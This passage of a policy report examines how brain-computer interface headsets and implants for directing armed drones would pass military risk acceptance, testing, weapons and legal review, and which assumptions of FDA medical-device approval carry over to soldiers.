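The Nimrod crash is strong evidence that a one-sided case can miss a fatal danger. It is weaker evidence that writing defeaters helps, because several of the errors were simple factual mistakes that a mechanic could have corrected. A better test would give several teams the same assurance case with deliberate flaws, such as a safeguard that doesn't exist or missing results for one soldier. Half the teams would write defeaters, and researchers would compare how many flaws each group found. The headset team could try a small version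 on its own reviewers before submitting its case, since reviewers who miss a planted flaw have probably missed other problems too.

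## Military approval and control of later changes

After reviewers finish assessing an assurance case, a named official must decide whether to field the system with the remaining risk, a decision called risk acceptance. American programmes also go through a system safety review, two kinds of testing, a legal review if the system is a weapon and, for some weapons, approval by three of the Pentagon's most senior officials. The number of these steps that apply to a headset depends mainly on what the drones can do.

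### Who signs for the risk

The programme manager runs the project and is responsible for its cost, schedule and system safety work. Under the Pentagon's acquisition rules, the grade of a risk determines who can accept it. The programme manager can accept Low and Medium risks. Serious risks go to the executive in charge of a group of programmes, and High risks go to the service's head of acquisition. A representative of the future users must also agree to Serious and High risks. The responsible official must accept a risk before anyone is exposed to the hazard, so the rule covers trials with soldiers as well as fielding.

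This arrangement has a weakness when error rates are uncertain. If the team can use an optimistic estimate to argue that a fatal accident is unlikely enough, the risk drops to Medium and the person with the most to gain from approval makes the decision. The earlier estimate for the headset changed tenfold with one assumption about the armed minute. Someone outside the programme should check the probability before anyone uses it to choose who signs.

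Developmental testing checks the system against its specification while engineers can still fix it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) supports this stage. Operational testing then checks whether ordinary troops can do their job with the system in realistic conditions. Each service has an operational test agency that doesn't report to the programme manager. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sits above these agencies and reports to the Secretary and to Congress. The Director approves the test plans of programmes on an oversight list, which might never include a cheap headset.

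### What the operational testers need

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how operational testers should evaluate AI. It suits the headset's decoder, which learns from labelled examples, but it excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test methods for them mature. It therefore does not cover the language model in an orchestrator. The general rules on operational testing still apply to the orchestrator, but testers have no equivalent manual for its language model.

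For the decoder, the manual requires a set of test data that the developers never see. This set must cover both unfamiliar conditions and conditions like those in training. The testers must also find out how often the system does something unintended and whether users can recognise and react to it in time. Survivability tests must include attacks such as poisoned training data.

The manual calls for accuracy, precision and recall but sets no pass mark for any of them. Precision, the share of outputs that are correct, would show that a decoder often outputs "engage" by mistake, but only if the test data contained a realistic amount of idle time.

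### When a headset becomes part of a weapon

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. The four drones are semi-autonomous because the operator chooses the target before ordering "engage".

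| Rule | Unarmed drones | Armed drones, operator selects the target | Armed drones, software selects the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| System safety standard | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Manual 5000.101, for the decoder | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Directive 3000.09's standards for testing and interfaces | Doesn't apply | Applies | Applies |
| Legal review as a weapon | Not normally needed | Needed | Needed |
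| Approval by three senior officials | Not needed | Not needed | Needed, except for some defensive and non-lethal uses |

The directive requires armed drones of either kind to have an interface that trained operators readily understand, that gives clear feedback on the system's status, and that has clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A programme that claims an exemption from senior approval is supposed to document its reasons before formal development and again before fielding.

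The wording of an order can determine whether an orchestrator needs senior review. The directive treats a particular formation of tanks as a group that an operator can select, but not tanks in general. An operator who orders "engage those three trucks" has selected the targets, but "engage any truck on the road" leaves the selection to the software. To avoid senior review, a programme would have to make the orchestrator reject the second order.

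Decoding errors don't change whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous, because the definition depends on who is meant to select the target. A headset that falsely outputs "engage" 72 times an hour would still be part of a semi-autonomous weapon as long as the operator had picked the target. A language model that fills in a missing target by mistake wouldn't change the category either. The directive counts faulty human-machine interaction as a failure and requires programmes to reduce unintended attacks to an acceptable level. But it leaves the checking to the ordinary review process, however inaccurate the interface is.

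*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, would widen the definition to include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. That would cover some orchestrators but probably not a headset, which does not select targets. A rule aimed at this gap would require senior review of any learned component that can start an attack by itself.

Senior officials must approve the weapon twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Both approvals require the agreement of the under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The under secretary for research must also agree to the first, and the under secretary for acquisition to the second. The evidence required before fielding includes realistic tests against a thinking enemy, a completed legal review, a plan for monitoring the weapon in use, and a demonstration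 that engineers can reprogram it quickly. All these officials are outside the programme, though they work under the same Secretary.

The Deputy Secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. A later law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days and explain it, according to AGORA, a database of AI legislation. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a loophole and quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had been required to undergo the review. That could mean nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it, or that the exemptions were broad.

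### The British route

JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable AI, dates from November 2024 and covers AI across British defence, including systems unrelated to weapons. Each main part of the ministry appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee how projects follow it. The policy applies alongside the safety regulators' requirements, so a headset that controls drones would also have to satisfy the military airworthiness rules.

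Those rules divide the decision among different roles. The engineering authority in the team that buys the aircraft vouches for its design. A separate authority in the service issues the release that sets the limits within which crews may fly it. A senior commander, the duty holder, is personally accountable for risk to life and decides whether it is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. The Military Aviation Authority regulates all of them but doesn't accept the risk for them. The requirements depend on the danger, so far fewer apply to a small unarmed drone than to an armed one.

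A duty holder is more independent of the project than an American programme manager, because someone else is responsible for delivering the equipment on time. But duty holders command the people who want the equipment. They are better placed to judge whether soldiers have trained enough than to notice that a supplier left idle time out of its test data.

### The lawyers' question

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States isn't, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when a service buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Adding a headset to armed drones already in service would probably count as a modification.

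In *Merging man and machine*, Koecke (2025) applies Article 36 to two hypothetical versions of a ground vehicle with a machine gun. In Mode A, the soldier finds a target through the vehicle's camera and fires by imagining a button press. In Mode B, the soldier watches a rapid series of images, and the gun fires when the soldier's brain reacts to a target, roughly 250 to 500 milliseconds after it appears. The soldier has not made a conscious decision by then, but can withdraw from control at any point.

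Koecke argues that the soldier becomes part of the weapon system in both modes, so Article 36 applies to the whole arrangement. She concludes that Mode B is unlawful because its operator can't exercise meaningful control, and so can't reliably tell civilians from combatants or weigh civilian harm against military advantage.

The argument against Mode B is persuasive, but Koecke applies it to "reactive" interfaces in general, which she defines as those that read subconscious responses to a stimulus. The tactile interface in the drone example also reads a response to a stimulus, the P300, which appears at about the same time. But its user has already decided on "hold" and deliberately attends to that spot. A lawyer should therefore ask whether the decision comes before the signal, whatever kind of signal the device measures.

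Mode A also needs scrutiny, because a soldier who consciously chooses every shot they order still doesn't control the gun's fire if most of its shots come from false activations. Legal reviewers should see the false activation rate, measured with soldiers who are moving and under stress.

### Speed and independence in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 staff to 46. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. The office kept its legal duties, so the change mostly affects how many programmes it can examine closely.

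The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 treats testing and certification as possible obstacles to fielding and sets up a board that can waive requirements not set by law. It argues that moving too slowly is a greater risk than fielding imperfectly aligned AI.

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered an annual review of it. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so a programme should check which text is in force before relying on the 2023 rules.

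The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents speed and control as compatible because fielded systems must still be "robust, steerable, controllable". A memo Hegseth signed on 28 September shows how the two could be combined. It applies only to weapons and sensors used against drones, so it wouldn't cover the four drones in their present role. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use. Officials must issue interim approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk, and any refusal needs a signed explanation. Lawyers get 10 days to review a weapon once they have the information they need.

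The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which reprints the official release, states that the services may repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use only if a material change creates a new risk.

This policy has serious arguments in its favor. A unit can be attacked while it waits for paperwork, and a second review of an identical system may find nothing new. But the policy also makes it harder to refuse approval than to grant it, which matters most when the evidence is limited.

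A week after the presidential memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed update could cause friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that enemies might deliberately trigger such incidents in hastily fielded systems. An ally that suffered such an incident might then close its bases or airspace to American forces. The attacks on EEG headsets and language models described earlier make deliberate triggering plausible, though he cites no case of it in his letter.

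Some critics of slow testing want different tests. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, recommends that safety rules for tests account for the different risk to human life when a vehicle has no crew. This makes sense for a drone that might crash on an empty range, but it doesn't help with a false "engage", which endangers people on the ground.

Hegseth set up Project Agincourt in the autumn of 2026 to speed the adoption of autonomous systems. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems the project expands. The project is meant to lead to a new Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, and Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that its leaders had set near-term deadlines.

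Combat can show better than any laboratory whether a headset survives mud and jamming, but it is a poor way to measure rare errors, because nobody under fire records idle hours or the orders they meant to give.

Independent testing can also be quick. A hundred soldiers wearing the headset six hours a day, with "engage" disconnected, would complete the 3,000 idle hours from the earlier calculation in five days. The main obstacle is finding the soldiers and someone independent to run the test.

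### Three changes after fielding

Whether the ban on repeat reviews applies depends on what counts as a material change. This is fairly easy to judge for a gun barrel, but a decoder can change every time a soldier puts on the headset. Three common changes affect different parts of the evidence.

| Change | Evidence that no longer holds | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| A new operator calibrates the headset | Error rates for the person using it | Misses and substitutions for each command, and a few idle hours |
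| Engineers retrain the decoder | Error rates for everyone, confidence thresholds, delays, and results of attacks on the old decoder | The withheld recordings, then live operators and outside attackers |
| The unit gets a new type of drone | Stopping distances, safe states, radio tests and the hazard analysis | Each command in each phase of flight, link loss, and operators' recovery times |

Manual 5000.101 requires test plans to state when, how and how often a model is trained. The approval should therefore cover the procedure for calibrating the interface to a new operator. It should also set a test that each new operator must pass, and a unit supervisor can then sign off the result. The test described earlier, 60 "hold" commands without a miss, would cover missed commands.

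False activations are harder to check for one person. Three idle hours without a false "engage" show only that the rate is below about one an hour. Even with the arming switch and confirmation step from the earlier example, a rate of one an hour could lead to one unintended attack in about 500 hours, which is 20 times the limit in the assurance case. The short test can identify a soldier for whom the headset works very badly, but the rest of the evidence has to come from the larger trial. If the new soldier differs from everyone in that trial, for example because they wear a hearing aid under the helmet, its results may not apply to them.

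Changes are harder to control when a decoder keeps adapting to its wearer, because it changes without anyone deciding to change it. Kapusta and colleagues describe this learning as drift inside the system. The simplest control is to let the decoder adapt only during scheduled calibration and to repeat the test each time.

Retraining a decoder on identical inputs can produce a different model, according to the manual. Compressing the model to fit on a headset can change it again, so testers need to test the exact version that soldiers will use.

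An updated decoder can be more accurate on average but miss more "hold" commands. Suppose the old decoder missed 2% of "hold" commands and the new one misses 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, testers need about 1,100 independent "hold" commands for each version. Testing both decoders on the same recordings would reduce that number. The recordings must stay hidden from the developers, and the testers should keep adding new ones, because a team that sees its score after every update will gradually fit its decoder to the test.

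Live trials come next. Soldiers who have learned to repeat every "hold" may keep doing so with a decoder that no longer needs it. Some earlier evidence still applies, including tests of the physical button and of the rules that keep drones apart. The unit should keep the old version so that it can switch back, and the manual calls for testers to support this.

MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, since 8 September 2026, the Pentagon's newest software rules have required a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. Teams must also record the models, versions and main datasets they used to generate or test software.

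A change to a new drone type may leave the decoder untouched, so its error rates largely carry over unless the new drone is louder or comes with a different display. Almost everything after the decoder must be reassessed. If the new drone dives twice as fast as the one in the earlier example, it travels 140 metres instead of 70 before the soldier notices that a "hold" has failed and a second "hold" arrives. That might be too late to save a bystander whom the soldier could have saved with the earlier drone.

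The directive also requires extra tests when a weapon gains a new operating state, such as steering into an empty field once it is too late to pull up. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no autonomous mode. If the new drone has a mode in which it hunts for targets by itself, it will generally need that review, even if the headset can't switch the mode on.

### Finding out who or what made the error

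Suppose the drones attack a truck and the soldier denies ordering it. A log that contains only "engage, confirmed, 14:02" would make the soldier look responsible, but it records the decoder's output, which may be wrong. Investigators need the signal the decoder received and enough information to run it through the same software again.

| What the records show | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The signal looks like walking, but the decoder output "engage" | Decoder error |
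| The signal is a clear "engage", and the display was correct | The soldier gave the order, or made the signal by accident |
| The signal is a clear "engage" for one drone, but the software had all four selected and the display didn't show it | The display misled the soldier |
| A spare sensor that doesn't touch the skin picked up the same pattern | Radio interference, perhaps deliberate |
| "Hold" left the headset on time but reached the drones four seconds later | Radio delay |

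To tell these cases apart, the headset has to save the unfiltered signal, the quality of each sensor's contact, and the decoder's score for every command, including those it rejected. The log also needs the decoder's version, the soldier's calibration file, the thresholds, each prompt and reply, every button press, and what the display showed. All the clocks must agree, or investigators can't tell whether "hold" came before or after "engage". If the stored signal doesn't produce the same output when investigators replay it, the log is incomplete or someone has altered it.

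These records needn't take much space. A wristband like Meta's, with 16 channels each measured 2,000 times a second, produces about 230 megabytes an hour if each measurement takes two bytes. Stolen recordings could reveal when soldiers tire, so the device could keep only the last ten minutes, encrypted, and save them permanently after an attack or when the soldier reports a fault.

Even a complete log can't directly show what a soldier intended. If the signal was clear and the display was correct, investigators have to use other evidence, such as radio calls, helmet video and what the soldier said immediately afterwards. They should also count the false prompts that came before the one the soldier accepted. A soldier who accepts a false prompt after dismissing 40 others in the same hour has made a mistake, but the designers made that mistake likely.

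Directive 3000.09 requires the people who authorise and direct a weapon's use, as well as its operator, to take appropriate care. The inquiry should therefore obtain the signed risk acceptance and compare its stated error rate with the rate in the unit's logs. If the headset had been producing false "engage" prompts ten times as often as the signatory was told to expect, someone should have withdrawn it before the attack.

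## Which assumptions of medical approval do not carry over

Medical approval of an implant would be good evidence about infection and electric shock, but weak evidence that a healthy soldier should have the implant or use it to direct four drones. Most steps in military approval concern what the drones might do. Medicine has far more experience with how an interface affects the operator's body, and a few patients have relied on a decoder for years. A company selling an implant to an army could therefore offer the implant's medical approval as proof of safety.

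### How the FDA judges a device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a medical device for an intended use, such as letting people with paralysis operate a computer, and weighs the benefits and risks for those people. A small risk of bleeding in the brain may be acceptable for someone who can't otherwise speak, but it would be clearly unacceptable in a game controller.

Devices fall into three classes by risk, as the FDA's *Regulatory Overview for Neurological Devices* explains. Most neurological devices are in class II, which includes aneurysm clips, or class III, which includes deep brain stimulators. The class helps determine which route a maker takes:

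| Route | What it allows |
|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Sale of a device that is substantially equivalent to one already on the market |
| De Novo classification | Sale of a new kind of device with low or moderate risk |
| Premarket approval | Sale of a high-risk device, after evidence that it is safe and effective |
| Humanitarian device exemption | Sale of a device for a condition that affects no more than 8,000 patients in the US, without the usual proof of effectiveness |
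| Investigational device exemption | A clinical study of an unapproved device, if the potential benefits justify the risks |

The FDA's *Implanted Brain-Computer Interface (BCI) Devices for Patients with Paralysis or Amputation* (2021) sets out the agency's recommendations for before and during a trial. A maker can propose another approach.

The bench tests cover electrodes, wires, casing, battery and radio. For any part that touches the brain for more than 30 days, the maker should address 12 kinds of biological effect, from irritation to cancer. Animal studies then examine the tissue around the implant. The FDA also wants tests of the complete system, including the wheelchair or robotic arm that the implant controls, because parts from different companies can create new risks when they interact.

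Human factors specialists look for mistakes people make with a device even when every part meets its specification. The maker should study who will use the device, where, and for what tasks. An early feasibility study tries a device on a few people while its design can still change. Such a study typically doesn't need full usability validation, but the FDA recommends using it to collect usability information.

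Trials should include home use, because a laboratory may not reveal the same risks. Investigators should follow participants for at least a year and record every adverse event, whether it comes from the surgery, the implant or the machine the implant controls.

### When a headset becomes a medical device

Under US law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or a function of the body. The same hardware can therefore be a medical device in one use and not in another. In April 2021 the FDA authorised an EEG headset that helps stroke patients regain control of an arm and hand, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2022). A similar headset that only reads signals and sends "hold" to a drone does not treat anyone or affect the body, so it probably falls outside the FDA's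 authority.

A headset sold as a control interface becomes a medical device if its maker also advertises that it detects concussion, because that is a diagnostic claim. A headset that estimates fatigue is a less clear case. The FDA generally doesn't enforce its device rules for low-risk products with claims about general wellness, but that policy excludes implants.

An implant for drone control would very likely count as a medical device even in a healthy soldier, since it physically changes the body. The FDA already regulates breast implants chosen for appearance alone. But its 2021 recommendations cover only implants for paralysis or amputation, and it asks makers of implants for other uses to consult it first. *Science & Tech Spotlight* listed as an open question how, "if at all", to regulate BCIs that augment human abilities.

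The FDA could evaluate an implant using a computer cursor, and the army could evaluate the drones using a button pad. Neither would then have tested the implant together with the drones.

### What implant trials have found

BrainGate is the largest and longest-running trial of an implanted BCI. Surgeons place one or two 96-electrode arrays in the motor cortex of people with severe weakness or paralysis in all four limbs. Wires lead from the arrays to a connector that passes through the scalp. *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface* (Rubin, Ajiboye and colleagues, 2023) covers 14 people who received implants between 2004 and 2021 and kept them for an average of 872 days.

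The team recorded 68 adverse events related to the device, six of them serious. About half were skin problems around the connector or the incision. The device caused no deaths or permanent increases in disability, and no surgeon had to remove one for safety reasons. None of the 14 participants had an infection inside the skull, but that result is compatible with a true infection rate of up to 19% per person at the 95% confidence level.

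A newer implant reaches the brain through a vein, so the surgeon doesn't open the skull. Investigators in the SWITCH trial followed four recipients for 12 months. In *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, Xing, Zhang and Tu (2026) report that scans found no clot or blockage in the vein. The recipients had eight mild adverse effects, such as bruising and anaemia, which all cleared up without treatment. Xing and colleagues point out that following four people for one year can't show how the vein reacts later or how easily a surgeon could remove the device.

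Commercial brain implants have advanced over the past year. On 25 November 2026, Neuralink announced that it had FDA permission for a pivotal trial in patients with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). A pivotal trial is a late-stage trial that can support an application to sell a device. The company has worked with more than 30 participants so far, but Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant remains unapproved.

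The three devices described here are at different stages, but all are for patients. In October 2026, Paradromics was still running an early feasibility study of an implant that turns intended speech into text. Precision Neuroscience has FDA clearance for a thin array that lies on the surface of the brain, and had placed it temporarily in 37 patients during other brain surgery, according to The Debrief's *Precision Neuroscience's Layer 7 Cortical Interface*. TechRadar's *Neuralink just got FDA approval to a launch a trial* notes that an implant that helps control a robotic glove is already on sale in China.

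### Seven assumptions

| What medicine usually assumes | What changes for the drone operator | Evidence that would fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The person at risk also benefits | The unit gains most of the benefit | Separate counts of what the operator and the unit gain and lose |
| Harm falls mainly on the user | A false "engage" hits other people | False activations per hour, and a hazard analysis that includes everyone near the drones |
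| The alternative is lost function | The operator can press a button | A trial against the button pad |
| Consent is free | The person asking may outrank the person answering | Refusal and withdrawal rates, and interviews by someone outside the unit |
| The setting is supportive | Nobody nearby may know how to fix the device or treat its wearer | Long exercises without technicians or specialist doctors |
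| Stopping is safe | An attack may be under way | Failures injected in every phase of a mission |
| People report harm openly | Secrecy and fear for a career discourage reports | Outside reviewers with security clearance, and a confidential way to report |

None of the seven assumptions is entirely true in medicine either, but a military programme that uses a medical result has to check whether the result depended on them.

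### Who benefits and who gets hurt

The FDA expects the potential benefit to the patient to outweigh the risk. It notes that someone who can't move their arms or legs may accept a brain implant more readily than someone who has lost one limb. A healthy soldier has even less to gain, since the implant would not restore any lost function.

The soldier benefits if the drones stop an attack on the unit, but most of the benefit goes to the army, and only the soldier has the surgery. Medicine sometimes accepts this arrangement, such as when a healthy person donates a kidney. But donors usually know whom they are helping and can refuse without disobeying anyone.

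BrainGate's figures allow an estimate of the risk from implants. Six serious events in 12,203 days is about one for every 5.6 years that a person has the implant. At that rate, 100 soldiers with implants for two years would have about 36 serious events. The estimate is crude because the participants were already seriously ill or injured, some problems followed soon after surgery, and newer implants don't need a connector through the scalp. But even a quarter as many events would be hard to justify if four buttons on a rifle worked as well.

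A headset can be harmless to its wearer and still cause false attacks. In the earlier example, shared causes produced a false attack about once every eight hours, despite an arming switch and a confirmation prompt. A trial that counted only injuries to wearers could report no adverse events.

Medical devices can harm bystanders too. A brain-controlled wheelchair can run into someone, and the FDA asks makers to analyse the hazards of software that drives one and to assess caregivers' safety in trials. *Science & Tech Spotlight* raises the possibility that a speech decoder could wrongly express legal or medical consent. Methods for studying harm to others therefore exist. But a wheelchair's maker tries to prevent every collision, while an armed drone is meant to strike a target, and a decoding error can direct that strike at the wrong people.

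### What the operator could use instead

For a patient, an unreliable implant can be far better than nothing. Xing and colleagues describe a woman in Utrecht who used an implant at home for almost seven years, and for more than three of those years it was the only way she could start a conversation. A device that decoded four out of five of her commands correctly might still have greatly improved her life.

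A soldier who can press the right button 99% of the time would lose by switching to that device. The value of the headset therefore depends on how often the soldier can't press a button at all. Suppose both hands are busy in 5% of the moments that call for "hold", and the headset detects 85% of attempts in any situation. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the headset and the button fail independently:

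| Equipment | "Hold" commands that get through |
|---|---|
| Button only | 94% |
| Headset only | 85% |
| Both | 99% |

The headset is worth having alongside the button but not instead of it. A trial that compared the headset with no interface, as if the soldier could not use their hands, would not show this. Researchers would also have to measure the 5% in real exercises, because the case for the headset depends on it.

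Patients often have alternatives as well, such as eye trackers, and some medical trials compare a device with another treatment. Some soldiers are also patients, which complicates the comparison further. Gielas, in *Wounds and Vulnerabilities* (2024), argues that US Special Operations Command should pursue implant research for its wounded members instead of waiting for implants that enhance healthy ones. Many of the wounded want to return to duty, and she cites a finding that 58% of amputees in the US Army's Special Forces stayed in service. If such a soldier receives an implant to move a prosthetic hand and later uses the implant to direct drones, the medical benefit justifies the surgery but not the new use, which needs its own evidence.

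### Consent within a chain of command

Volunteers in a US device trial must give informed consent and can leave without penalty. The FDA warns against consent forms that lead people to overestimate their chance of benefiting. Soldiers can sign the same form, but they may feel pressure to volunteer because the officer asking them may also influence their next promotion.

US rules address this problem. By law, the Pentagon can fund research on a person only if that person consents in advance or, when the research is meant to benefit them, if their legal representative does. The Secretary of Defense can waive this requirement only for research on a medical product that the armed forces need, and only if the research may directly benefit the subject. A drone-control implant in a healthy soldier would fail the benefit condition. Pentagon policy also bars superiors from influencing a subordinate's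 decision about taking part and from attending recruitment sessions. When researchers recruit soldiers as a group for a study with more than minimal risk, an independent ombudsman must be present.

These protections apply to research. The federal rules on human subjects exclude operational activities that an agency authorises for national security, so an army could avoid them by describing a headset's first months in a unit as training. That may be reasonable for a headset that only touches the skin, since armies don't ask soldiers to consent to using a new radio. But an implant requires surgery and can't be taken off at the end of a shift, so an army shouldn't order anyone to have one, whatever it calls the programme.

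Soldiers also have fewer legal remedies for injury. In 1958 the US Army secretly gave LSD to James Stanley, a sergeant who had volunteered to test protective clothing. The Supreme Court ruled in 1987 that he couldn't sue, because his injury arose from military service. A consent form for an implant should therefore state who pays for treatment and lost earnings, since a soldier can't count on recovering those costs in court.

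A patient who is losing the ability to speak may also feel that they have no real choice about using a device. But that pressure comes from the disease, and the doctor can honestly offer the option of not using it. In a military unit, the pressure may come from the people who need the device to work.

Refusal rates help show whether soldiers' consent is voluntary. If researchers privately offered brain surgery to 40 healthy soldiers and nobody declined, they should suspect pressure. They should also follow the careers of those who refuse, because other soldiers will quickly notice if nobody who refused gets promoted.

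### Far from a clinic

A BCI patient at home usually has help. The FDA recommends that trials consider whether a caregiver can start the system, call the doctor, and check every day for wound problems and changes in behaviour. Until October 2026, Paradromics accepted only participants who lived within four hours' drive of a study site.

In Gielas's account, by contrast, special operations troops often work in small groups with one or two medics, and evacuation can take a long time or be impossible. A unit could train soldiers to check one another's implants, but those soldiers would have other duties.

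Small lapses in care mattered even in BrainGate. One participant missed two doses of preventive medication during the move from hospital to home and had a seizure four days after surgery. Another lost much of the signal when caregivers pushed the connector too hard against a headrest. A helmet or a fall could cause a similar loss for a soldier, though an implant entirely under the skin would be less exposed.

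That seizure patient and another who had seizures after surgery both had earlier traumatic brain injuries, which the investigators believed had raised their risk. Such injuries are among the most common medical incidents in special operations training, according to Gielas. The troops most likely to try an implant early could include many for whom it is unusually risky. The SWITCH participants took two drugs that reduce clotting for three months, then aspirin for the rest of the year. These drugs could make a soldier's gunshot wound bleed more.

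A healthy 25-year-old may recover from surgery better than many of BrainGate's participants, so some medical risks could be lower in soldiers. Only a study of comparable people could establish that, and it would have to expose healthy volunteers to those risks first. A headset's reliability in the field is much easier to test, because an army can send a unit on a two-week exercise without the company's technicians and count how many headsets still work at the end.

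### When the device stops

Many medical devices, such as ventilators, are dangerous to switch off. Xing and colleagues treat the loss of a function as a safety problem if it could cause clinically meaningful harm or leaves the patient without an effective fallback. The Utrecht woman's implant became unreliable and she stopped using it 7.5 years after the operation, although nobody found a technical fault.

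Their test also suits the drone operator. Choosing a safe state for the drones deals with the next few seconds, but over months an operator can also get out of practice with the button pad. A programme could measure this in a simulator by taking the headset away without warning after three months of use and comparing operators' times on the pad with those from their first week. If they are slower, regular practice with the pad should be a condition of using the headset.

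Removing an implant is another way to stop using it, but removal can itself cause harm. Surgeons removed the arrays of five BrainGate participants who had had them for more than a year. Three of the operations had no complications. In another, a piece of brain tissue up to 7 millimetres long came away with the array. In the fifth, the surgeon judged it unsafe to search for the full length of two fine wires, and a scan suggested that a piece might remain. The team detected no lasting effects in either person.

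A soldier who leaves the army at 30 could live with an implant, or with what remains of it, for another 50 years. Veterans' health care in the US can depend on how a person left the service and on whether a condition is connected to it. The army should therefore settle the main questions in writing before surgery:

- The soldier can have the implant removed, or keep it switched off, at public expense and regardless of the type of discharge.
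- A named hospital continues the check-ups and has access to the implant's records.
- The army pays for spare parts and software support even if the manufacturer closes.
- The army disconnects the implant from its systems and tells the soldier what happens to the recordings.

The soldier should also be able to ask for the device to be removed during service. The unit would then lose an operator, so the decision should belong to the soldier and a doctor who doesn't answer to the unit's commander. In medicine, Xing and colleagues found support for discussing removal, continued care and their costs in advance, but no universal legal rule on who must provide them.

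### Secrecy and silence

Once a device is on the market, its maker must tell the FDA when it learns that the device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. BrainGate's investigators went further and published details that other teams can learn from, including an embarrassing connector failure caused by the way the maker had sterilised the part, and problems as minor as skin irritation.

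An army has good reasons to hide some of the equivalent facts. An enemy who knew that "hold" often fails in heavy rain would attack in heavy rain. But secrecy also hides bad results from people who could spot a mistake, and the programme's own staff decide what to classify.

Soldiers may not report problems. Gielas describes a "show no weakness" culture in special operations, where troops play down injuries partly because they want to stay with their unit. An operator who gets headaches from an implant, or who sees false "engage" prompts all day, may keep quiet for the same reason. Automatic logs would record the false prompts, but they would not detect the headaches.

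Medicine is less open than its rules suggest. Neuralink announced its pivotal trial without stating how many people would take part or how long it would run. Xing and colleagues cite a group of 112 studies of BCIs for movement, of which only 17.9% assessed clinical outcomes. An army could still partly match good medical practice by publishing the number of infections, seizures and implant removals, which would help an enemy very little, while keeping the decoder's weaknesses secret. Reviewers with security clearance and no stake in the programme would need to see both kinds of information.

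### What does carry over

Military service doesn't change how brain tissue reacts to an implant. Medical tests of toxicity, sterility, leaking casings, overheating batteries and electrical safety should count as evidence in a military assurance case, as long as the hardware is the same and the tests covered the conditions soldiers will meet. An implant that works after ordinary shipping and storage may not survive a parachute landing. A headset needs much less testing, mainly checks that its materials don't poison cells, irritate the skin or cause allergies.

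The FDA's approach to risk management transfers almost unchanged. The FDA asks manufacturers to list hazards and their causes in a table, check that no single failure creates an unacceptable risk, and explain why the remaining risk is tolerable. An army only has to extend the list to cover hazards to people near the drones. Usability testing also transfers, provided the participants are tired soldiers wearing helmets.

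Follow-up should last longer in soldiers than the year the FDA recommends for trials. Xing and colleagues describe a study of arrays removed from three people after 956 to 2,130 days, which found material damage that electrical measurements didn't reliably reveal. An army that knows where its veterans live is well placed to track such problems for decades.

Cybersecurity requirements for medical devices are a useful minimum. In 2017 the FDA approved new software for about 465,000 pacemakers in the US because someone nearby could have reprogrammed them by radio. Since 2023, companies seeking to sell a medical device that can connect to the internet have had to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses after sale and a list of the device's software components. An army should demand both from the headset's supplier, but it also has to plan for the state-backed attackers in its own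 threat model.

Advance approval of planned changes may be the most valuable part of medical approval to borrow, because a decoder changes so often. Under a 2022 law, the FDA can approve a plan that lists future changes to a device and how the maker will test each one. The maker can then carry out those changes without a new application. An August 2026 decision applied a similar idea to the experimental Paradromics implant. Patients' own laptops, tablets and phones can now join the system after an agreed testing process, without separate approval for each device, according to HospiMedica's *FDA Approval Clears Path for BCI Integration with Personal Computing Devices* (2026).

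For the drone headset, such a plan could cover scheduled user calibration, replacement electrodes of the same design and retraining on new recordings. Each change would have a test and a limit. For instance, a retrained decoder could go into service only if tests showed that missed "hold" commands and false "engage" outputs had each risen by no more than a small, stated amount. The plan should exclude a lower threshold for "engage", a fifth command or a new type of drone, since those change the hazards.

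A new laptop is a minor change for a patient who writes messages, because a slow screen only delays a sentence. A drone operator using the same laptop could see a bystander late. The army can copy the form of the medical plan, but it has to work out for itself which changes are minor.
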